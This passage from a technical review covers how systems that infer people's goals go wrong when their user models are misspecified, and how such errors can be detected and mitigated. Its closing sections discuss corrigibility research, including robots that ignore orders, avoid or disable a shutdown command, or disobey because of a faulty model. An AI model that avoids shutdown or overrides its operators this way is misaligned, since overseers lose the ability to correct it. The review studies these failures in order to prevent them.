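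The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions the system observed. Real people are unlikely to have a bias that matches the dataset so closely. The result shows that a model's closeness to the user's behavior does not by itself guarantee a small error about the user's goals, but it provides little evidence about the size of typical errors.

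Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which the error stays bounded. The data must determine a unique θ under the person's real way of responding. In addition, the logarithm of each response's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, both for the real person and for the model. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between person and model

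where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually encounters, given their true goal.

For example, suppose a system assumes that a person says "yes" with probability σ(θ), but this person is agreeable and says it with probability σ(θ + 0.5). If their θ is 0, they say "yes" 62% of the time, and after many answers the system infers a θ of 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The divergence is 0.030, and if θ can only lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.149, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.41. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the largest possible error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

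Lowering the limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the bound is compatible with Milli and Dragan's proof that a better predictor can infer goals worse. The bound also doesn't help much with the jazz listener, because the two user models in that example are far apart. For someone who enjoys jazz and holds back, the divergence from the model of free "likes" is 0.83.

The curvature condition can fail in simple tasks. In one of the paper's examples, on a grid of nine squares, moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, so a move up is evidence for two separate ranges of θ.

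In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control over events. The error in θ grew gradually with the bias. They also asked ten people to fly a simulated lunar lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the position of the landing pad, starting with a model of a near-perfect pilot. Its estimate became more accurate as the researchers blended that model with the imitation program. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the goal was a single number and each new model moved directly towards the correct one. A designer who refines a model by hand can't count on that kind of steady progress.

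### Which errors common models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which kinds of error are harmless for a system with unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one. Their stricter standard requires both functions to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

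| Assumed user | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax with rationality β | Any, if the person takes the best action most often in every situation | A wrong β only |
| Balances reward against keeping actions random | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

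With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also describes this trade-off between β and the scale of the rewards.

None of the three models tolerates an error in the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, or in the *dynamics*, the rules for what happens after each action. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a nearly right discount factor does not guarantee a nearly right result, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

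In an invented example, entering a café earns 90 points, and leaving it, which the visitor must do at the next step, loses 100. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so a visit is worth nothing and the person behaves as if the café had no rewards attached. With a discount factor of 0.95, a visit is worth −5, or −5,000 if both rewards are a thousand times larger. Scaling the rewards this way doesn't change the behaviour of the person with a factor of 0.9. A system that wrongly assumes 0.95 therefore gets the same evidence from people with and without the café rewards, although their goals are far apart by its own discounting. Whatever it infers must be badly wrong for at least one of them. A discount factor closer to the truth doesn't remove the problem, because larger rewards can make the goals differ just as much.

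Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a wrong discount factor causes a divergence at most proportional to the error in the factor. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones like the café's, while Hong and colleagues assume a reward function with parameters that meet their conditions. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the designer restricts the possible goals. Restricting them to a short list of plausible goals is therefore useful, provided that the real goal is on it.

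For a user who plans ahead, the dynamics include how the system chooses its next item. If the user misjudges how it chooses, the planning model has the wrong dynamics for them, even if it is right about everything else.

Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can lead to large errors about the reward function, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with that function. The proof relies on people who hardly care about anything in the task, so a tiny change in their behaviour can reverse their apparent preference. Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely.

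### People who are still learning what they want

In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming a softmax user impaired inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. A system that assumed a softmax user concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the better one.

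*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied another common mistake, assuming that people already know what they like. A simulated person has four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the person doesn't know. In each of 50 rounds, the person requests an option, a robot decides which option they get, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the requests.

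The researchers trained one robot for each of five ways a person might learn, and a sixth for a person who already knows the best option and requests it except for occasional random slips. The table shows how each robot changed the person's total reward compared with having no robot.

| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
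| Usually requests the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, switches if it didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy choice based on optimistic estimates | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no help. These are large effects, since the best learner on its own fell only 3.2 points short of always getting the best option. (The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right model because the training found only approximately the best robot.)

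After the first five requests from the first kind of learner, a robot that ignored the user's learning gave the true payoff probabilities about 20% less posterior density than its prior had, so it would have been better off with no observations. A robot with the right model gave them about 60% more density than the prior had.

The error can reinforce itself. Suppose the person tries one option, gets lucky and requests it again. The robot takes the repeated requests as evidence that the person knows the option is best and keeps choosing it, so the person never finds out that another is better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, a person who always requests the option that has worked best so far and a robot that always picks the most requested option have a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong one.

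A robot sometimes helped even when its model of the learner was inaccurate. The robot trained for the first kind of learner helped all four imperfect learners. But that first learner benefited only from the robot trained for it, and the robot trained for near-optimal learning made every learner but one worse off. Nobody has shown which of these learners real people resemble in this task.

### Options the person never considered

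A system that correctly models how people choose can still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

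Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot expects someone who wants good value to pick the flashy packet 20% of the time and someone who likes the packaging to pick it 80% of the time. Each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds of the wrong goal by four, so starting from even odds, they reach 64 to 1 after three shopping trips. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet, it would learn nothing about their taste from the purchases.

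Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in four simulated grids with patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best route they could think of, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set of routes. The table shows how much reward the robot lost, averaged over 24 cases of each kind, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Mean loss |
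|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes were harmless. The mean in the last row is high because of a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7. These happen when the person chooses the worst of the routes the robot considers. For example, someone who dislikes lava but can think only of routes through five or six squares of it picks the one with five. If the robot doesn't know about the route with six and thinks the person rejected routes with fewer than five, it concludes that they like lava.

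The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly. The person demonstrates the same route in both cases, so swapping the person's set for the robot's turns each loss into an equal gain.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot thought they had also considered avoiding the lava by never reaching the goal. This error lost 0.666. They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the harmless kinds of error more likely. That advice would not have helped the shopper, whose robot went wrong because it assumed too many options.

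### What makes it possible to learn both

Recent research on learning goals and user models together succeeds by adding an assumption or a new kind of data. One such assumption is that the goal is already known, which leaves only the user model to learn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how their serves affect their chances, which was possible because the researchers could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win. *More Than Irrational* also assumed a known objective when it inferred a user's memory limits from the user's moves.

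*Dynamic Discrete Choice* explains that a researcher who knows people's beliefs and discount factor can infer rewards instead by using an "anchor" action in each situation, one whose reward is already known. Observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. This helps in the café example because rewards that cancel out for one person don't cancel out for someone who discounts differently.

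Observing an agent in a different group can have a similar effect. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents who care to some degree about each other's rewards. If a candidate goal explains an agent's behaviour in one group but not in another, the observer can reject it. Observing only a single group leaves many candidates, even when the observer knows how altruistic each agent is.

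Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much an observer must assume about a person who is still learning. One weak assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, the observer can learn which action is best by guessing that it is the latest one the person took. But no method can reliably recover the full reward function, because someone who settles on the best option may reveal nothing about how the other options compare.

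A stronger assumption is that the person chooses by a softmax with a known β, based on estimates that approach the true rewards quickly enough. If the observer also knows the sum of the rewards, it can then recover each one from how often the person takes each action. It needs the sum because the frequencies determine only the differences between rewards. With a β of 1, for instance, an action the person takes 60% of the time is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than one they take 30% of the time.

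*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids a detailed user model. The designer declares how far from optimal each of several people might be, and the method finds every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits. This gives a set of possible goals rather than a single one, and adding people can make the set smaller. But if the designer sets too strict a limit for someone, the set may exclude the true goal.

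## Detecting that no candidate fits, and what to do then

A posterior only ranks the candidates against each other, so the system has to check whether the best one fits by comparing that candidate's predictions with what the user does.

Statisticians do this with a *predictive check*. For the word-search program, it would go like this:

1. Draw a goal and an α at random from the posterior.
2. Simulate a person with that goal and α answering the questions the program really asked.
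3. Summarise the simulated answers in one number, such as how many were "yes".
4. Repeat this a thousand times and see where the real number falls among the simulated ones.

The *posterior predictive p-value* is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real data. If it is very small, the real person did something that the fitted model almost never produces. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, consider such checks a key part of Bayesian analysis because a failure exposes a problem with the model's assumptions.

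The choice of number in step 3 matters a lot. Suppose the system knows the goal, and the coin-tosser from earlier answers the same two questions 20 times each, saying "yes" ten times to each. Planning users say "yes" to the two questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and passive users with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The total of 20 "yes" answers looks unremarkable, since about one simulated session in ten has at least that many. But on the second question, no α raises the probability of a "yes" above 0.2, so the probability of ten or more in 20 answers is at most 0.26%. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checking subgroups like this, especially groupings that the model leaves out.

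The order of answers can also matter. If a person strictly alternates between "yes" and "no" for 15 answers to the first question, the count fits the mixture well, but the mixture gives a probability of at most 1 in 16,384 that the answer changes all 14 times. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) suggests testing the features of the data that researchers care about. For a user model, those are the answers that most affect the inferred goal.

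Passing a check proves much less than failing one. The check judges the model on the same answers used to fit it, which makes the fit look better than it is, as *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) points out. Predicting each answer before learning from it avoids this problem. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends predictive checks for finding gross misfits quickly, but warns that a wrong posterior can pass them.

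Failures are hard to detect in short sessions. Suppose a system has settled on the passive model, which predicts "yes" 30% of the time, and raises an alarm when the number of "yes" answers reaches a threshold that fewer than 1% of passive users would reach. For 15 answers, the threshold is ten, and someone who says "yes" half the time reaches it in only 15% of sessions. For 100 answers, the threshold is 42, and the same person reaches it in 96% of sessions. A system with many users can pool their sessions to find a common misfit sooner, though pooling can hide an unusual person.

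### A test that runs during the interaction

Standard checks often assume independent observations, which an interactive session doesn't provide. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test without that assumption. It takes one hypothesis about another agent's behaviour, which can be a single user model or a posterior-weighted blend of several. After each action, the test does the following:

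1. Add the action to a record of what the agent really did.
2. Draw an action from the hypothesis, given the same history, and add it to an artificial record.
3. Score both records for agreement with the hypothesis, and average the difference between the scores over time.
4. Build more artificial records in the same way (50 were enough in the experiments) to learn how large this difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.
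5. Reject the hypothesis if the real difference is far outside the usual range.

One of the scores divides the probability of the person's action by that of the most likely action. Under the passive hypothesis above, a "no" to the first question scores 1 and a "yes" scores 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A passive person averages 0.83, and someone who says "yes" half the time averages 0.71.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set the rejection threshold at 0.01, but they calculate the p-value in an unusual way. They fit a curve to the artificial differences and divide its height at the real difference by its height at the peak. For a bell curve, a ratio below 0.01 means the real difference is more than three standard deviations from the mean, which happens by chance about 0.24% of the time. A system that repeats the test after every answer still has many chances to raise a false alarm.

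In 1,000 simulated interactions between agents that ignored each other's actions, the test was often right at nearly 100% of time steps, with up to 20 possible actions. It did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses when its only score compared overall frequencies, for the same reason that the total of 20 "yes" answers looked unremarkable. Each interaction lasted 10,000 steps, so a test that needed 100 steps to reject a wrong hypothesis would still be right at 99% of them. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the test would perform in a session of 15 questions.

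When the agents adapted to each other, the test rarely rejected a correct hypothesis but often failed to reject a wrong one. The test uses only the behaviour that the system's own actions provoke. Accuracy improved a lot for some kinds of agent when the system acted at random, because this revealed more of their behaviour. A music player that plays only familiar songs could run this test for years without detecting that its model is wrong about new ones.

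### A falling β as a warning

The rationality parameter can help detect that no candidate fits, using less computation. If a person seems to choose almost at random under every goal the system considers, the person may be careless, or the system's models may leave out something that would explain the choices.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, take the second view and call β "model confidence". In their example, a small quadcopter flies through a room where someone is walking. The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, updates them with every step the person takes, and gives older evidence less weight. When β is low, the person's predicted positions spread out and the quadcopter leaves more room.

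Confidence can fall much faster than it builds up. Suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, and at each step the person can make a good move or one that is worse by 1. Starting from even odds, after ten good moves the odds are about 800 to 1 that β is 10. A bad move has a probability of 0.00005 if β is 10 and 0.49 if β is 0.05, so a single bad move shifts the odds to about 13 to 1 that β is 0.05.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When the person walked straight to a known goal, learning β made little difference. When the person stepped around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, the version that learned β almost always kept a safe distance, while the versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer and took longer. When the person walked to an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the version that learned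 β was several seconds faster. The fixed values were extremes, so a moderate fixed β might have done better. Because the walks were recorded, the people also couldn't react to the quadcopter.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β to decide whether to learn from a correction. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm away from their own body. The robot does not represent distance from people, but the push also brings the cup nearer to the table, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup low.

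Their robot works out the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. It then estimates

β = k / (2 × (size of real push squared − size of smallest push squared))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 7 and a real push of squared size 10, the estimate is 3.5 if the smallest push has a squared size of 9, and 0.44 if it is 2. A low value suggests that the person was correcting something else. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction was relevant, using labelled examples, and learns less when that probability is low.

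In recordings of 12 people pushing the arm, the estimates were significantly higher for relevant corrections (p = 0.0017). Another study, also with 12 people, compared this cautious robot with one that learned from every push. When people corrected something outside the robot's model, the cautious robot's behaviour ended up significantly closer to what they wanted (p = 0.001), and they noticed less unintended learning. When the correction was relevant, there was no significant difference, but a study this small is weak evidence that caution does no harm. The estimates for relevant corrections also varied widely, so the robot will sometimes ignore a push it should have learned from.

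This alarm fails when a wrong goal explains the answers well, because β then stays high. This would happen with the person who wants "football" but answers "racket", as a passive user who wants "bread" would. A low β can also mean that the person is careless. Careless mistakes should be scattered across questions, while a missing feature should cause mistakes mainly on questions where that feature matters, so comparing mistakes across types of question can help to separate the two.

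*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work with faster computation, which helps a robot react sooner but doesn't remove the blind spot.

### Limiting what one answer can do

A designer can also make the update depend less on each response. The simplest way is to assume that people sometimes respond at random. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips and assumed a 10% chance that the person picks uniformly at random.

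For a yes/no question, this changes a candidate's probability p to 0.9p + 0.05, which lies between 0.05 and 0.95. One answer can therefore shift the odds between two candidates by at most 19 to 1. This limit matters most for models that give some responses a probability near zero. In the two-item example with a perfectly rational planning user, one "yes" would make the system 95% sure of an item instead of certain, so later answers could change that conclusion. If the person really is perfectly rational, the system needs an extra question or two.

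The random component helps little when the same error repeats. For the question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, it changes them to 0.86 and 0.32. If a user says "yes" to 50 of 100 such questions, the fixed-type odds for the planning model rise only from 4 in 10^19 to about 1 in 7 trillion, so the system remains almost certain that the user is passive.

### Learning more slowly on purpose

*Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In the same example, 50 "yes" and 50 "no" answers give the planning model odds of (3/7)^50. A power of 0.1 turns this into (3/7)^5, or about 1 to 69, so the passive model has a probability of 98.6%. After 1,000 answers in the same proportion, the tempered odds would be (3/7)^50, the same as the untempered odds after 100.

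Tempering helps more when two candidates are about equally wrong. For the candidates that predict "yes" 30% and 70% of the time and a user who says it half the time, the typical odds after 100 answers are about 4,800 to 1. A power of 0.1 reduces them to 2.3 to 1.

The drawback is slower learning when a candidate is right. With a power of 0.1, the fixed-type probability of a planning user exceeds 0.95 after 27 "yes" answers instead of three, and 27 answers is more than a whole round of the word-search game.

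*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews ways to set the power. Most are meant to match the spread of the posterior to how much the estimates would actually vary between datasets. A single power generally can't do this for every parameter, so a value that suits α may not suit θ. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes another rule, which sets the power so that the expected information gain from real data equals what an ordinary update would gain if the model were correct.

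An obvious alternative is to treat the power as one more unknown and let Bayes' rule learn it. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, and it tended to choose a power near 1, which didn't fix the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a method called SafeBayes instead. It tries a range of powers, 25 in their experiments, from 1 down to 1/256. For each power, it goes through the data in order:

1. Compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
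2. Draw a candidate from that posterior, and measure how badly it predicts the next observation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives. SafeBayes uses the average of this loss over all possible draws.
3. Add up the losses, and choose the power with the smallest total.

Ordinary Bayes scores the candidates' averaged prediction, which can be good even when every candidate is bad. Weighting the 30% and 70% candidates equally gives a prediction of 50%, the best possible for a user who answers by coin toss, with an average loss of 0.69 per answer. Either candidate alone has an average loss of 0.78, which SafeBayes uses instead.

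Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes on the regression problem in which standard Bayes had moved to ever more complicated models. SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. In one illustration with 100 data points, it chose a power of about 0.4. They admit picking the data to cause trouble. The data were also numerical measurements, not people's responses.

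SafeBayes wouldn't reliably help with the coin-tosser, because both candidates have the same expected loss at every power, so its choice of power would be random. An earlier convergence theorem for the method also assumes that the data are independent and that there is a limit on how much more probable one candidate can make an observation than another. The random-response component would provide a limit of 19, but it wouldn't make the data independent. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) says that how to choose the power is still being researched.

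### Allowing for users who change

Sometimes no candidate fits because the person changes how they answer partway through. Suppose a planning person answers "yes" to the question with probability 0.9 and a passive person with probability 0.3. If we assume the person's type is fixed, ten "yes" answers bring the odds to 59,049 to 1 in favor of planning. If the person then becomes passive, each "no" divides those odds by only 7, so it takes six "no" answers before the odds favor passive.

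Suppose instead that the system assumes a 5% chance, before each answer after the first, that the person has switched to the other type. After ten "yes" answers, the probability that the person is a planning user is 0.974. One "no" lowers it to 0.64, and a second lowers it to 0.20. The system adapts faster to a real switch, but it also loses much of its confidence whenever a planning user happens to answer "no", which occurs one time in ten for this question.

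This update is an example of the *fixed-share* rule, which *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) gives in a form equivalent to

new belief = (1 − s) × old belief + s × prior

The system applies the rule between observations. With two candidates and an even prior, a 5% chance of switching means s is 0.1, because half of the redistributed probability returns to the candidate it came from. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, note that the rule reduces to ordinary Bayes when s is 0. When s is 1, the rule becomes a mixture with fixed weights, so the system learns nothing about the person's type.

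Another approach is to detect when the user switches from one type to another. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes a method that turns the history of each type's likelihood into an image and uses a neural network to detect a switch. This can help when a teammate switches to a type that the system had almost ruled out. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), a robot sharing a workspace with a partner estimates the partner's current type, the probability that the partner has just switched, and the partner's next action. The paper measures safety by the worst detection rate across plausible conditions, because a good average can hide a setting in which the robot regularly misses the switch. Both methods assume that the new type is one of the candidates.

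### Asking or doing less

None of these repairs supplies the missing user model. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up to the work by Bobu and colleagues, makes the same point about β, which reduces unintended learning but doesn't identify what the person wanted. When a check fails, the system therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the failed model. It can leave more room, as the quadcopter did, or stop learning from the response, as the robot arm did. If people can repeat themselves, it can also interpret them literally.

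Asking for help is often better, if the system can work out what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that detects which features people's demonstrations have neglected, describes them in ordinary language, and asks for demonstrations that cover them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's goals significantly better than random requests did. The method works for neglected features that the robot already represents. A robot with no concept of distance from people could detect that something was wrong but couldn't name the missing feature, so it would have to ask a more open question.

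A system can also learn from past cases when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on records of earlier missions to call a human operator when it can't make progress alone and help is likely to be useful. In simulated and physical user studies, this improved performance and reduced the operator's workload. A rule learned this way doesn't require a user model that can detect its own failure, but its quality is limited by the range of cases in the records.

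### Obeying when the model looks wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do what it estimates the person really wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the best robot sometimes disobeys and gets more reward than one that always obeys.

The result can reverse when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that was missing some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The paper concludes that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

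Their robot can also test whether its model is missing features. After a single order, it infers the goal that makes that order most probable, so it should nearly always obey. It should disobey only when no goal in its model can explain the order. Suppose a coffee machine's model describes drinks only by size and strength, and both increase from small to medium to large. No fixed preference for more or less of each makes the medium drink the unique best choice, so an order for a medium coffee shows that the model lacks something.

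The robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates the share it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. If that share is clearly below 1, it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

### Why uncertainty may not keep a system correctable

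A robot that is unsure about its goal has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it may go ahead. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks +10 has probability 0.6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, because they will stop the robot whenever the action is bad.

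If the person is right only with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only when q is above 0.6. For payoffs of this form, a robot that favours the action should wait only if it thinks the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. If a wrong user model has made the robot 99.9% sure, it will therefore defer only to someone it considers right more than 99.9% of the time.

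If a designer uses β as a warning but the robot takes a low β to mean that the person is unreliable, the robot will defer less just when its own model is most likely to be wrong. A low β should lower the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and should not count as a reason to ignore the off switch.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty can fail even when the person is not careless. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the robot doesn't know which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

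A faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot ignores orders to take the safe action despite its uncertainty about θ. When θ is 1, the risky action actually loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases and takes 2.5 points off the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't achieve a positive average whatever orders they give.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to follow it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The average is then 0.9. But the robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong, and a reward that leaves it indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit.

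Carey also objects to the test by Milli and colleagues. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time. Carey recommends a separate shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and works even if the robot's prior, goals and list of actions are wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove the module.

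The original theorems remain true, since they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey's argument is that a shutdown button exists for the cases in which they are not. Later work narrows the guarantee further:

- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate a person's preferences from their signals. With a fully rational person, it never disables the switch. With an imperfect one, uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch alone, which doesn't mean that uncertainty is sufficient.
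- *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has an assistant that knows which operating system some code suits and a user who knows which one the computer runs. Even if the user is rational, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without asking.
- Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that their limit on a literal robot's belief appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. The person's correction may then fail to register, even though the robot is uncertain and the reward function is right.

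*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. It also discusses an idea it attributes to Christiano, that training a robot by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown might make deference a stable habit. The robot wouldn't have to calculate that deferring is worthwhile, so an error in its user model need not directly undermine the habit. This leaves open whether the habit would hold in situations unlike the training.

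### A checklist

The shutdown test comes first below because every later step relies on some part of the system working. The last row covers errors that no predictive check can find, as with the listener who enjoys jazz but rarely presses "like".

| Question | Symptom of failure | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a person stop the system when its beliefs are wrong? | In a test with a deliberately false goal, the system ignores or avoids the stop command | Don't deploy it; build a separate override |
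| 2. Do the candidates predict different answers to the planned questions? | The belief about α stays as wide as the prior | Change the questions |
| 3. Can any goal explain the person's responses? | β falls under every goal, or the person gives an order that no goal makes best | Stop learning from those responses and ask an open question |
| 4. Does the best candidate predict new answers? | Real answers fall outside the simulated range for one type of question | Add a candidate or feature for that type; act cautiously until then |
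| 5. Did the fit fail suddenly? | Predictions are good up to some point and bad afterwards | Allow for switching |
| 6. Does one answer overturn the belief? | The odds jump by a factor of hundreds or more | Add a random-response component |
| 7. Do similar sessions lead to opposite conclusions? | The system is nearly certain each time, but of different candidates | Temper the update, or use a mixture |
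| 8. Do people accept what the system does for them? | Predictions are good, but people keep correcting or undoing the results | Question the inferred goal, and get evidence of another kind |
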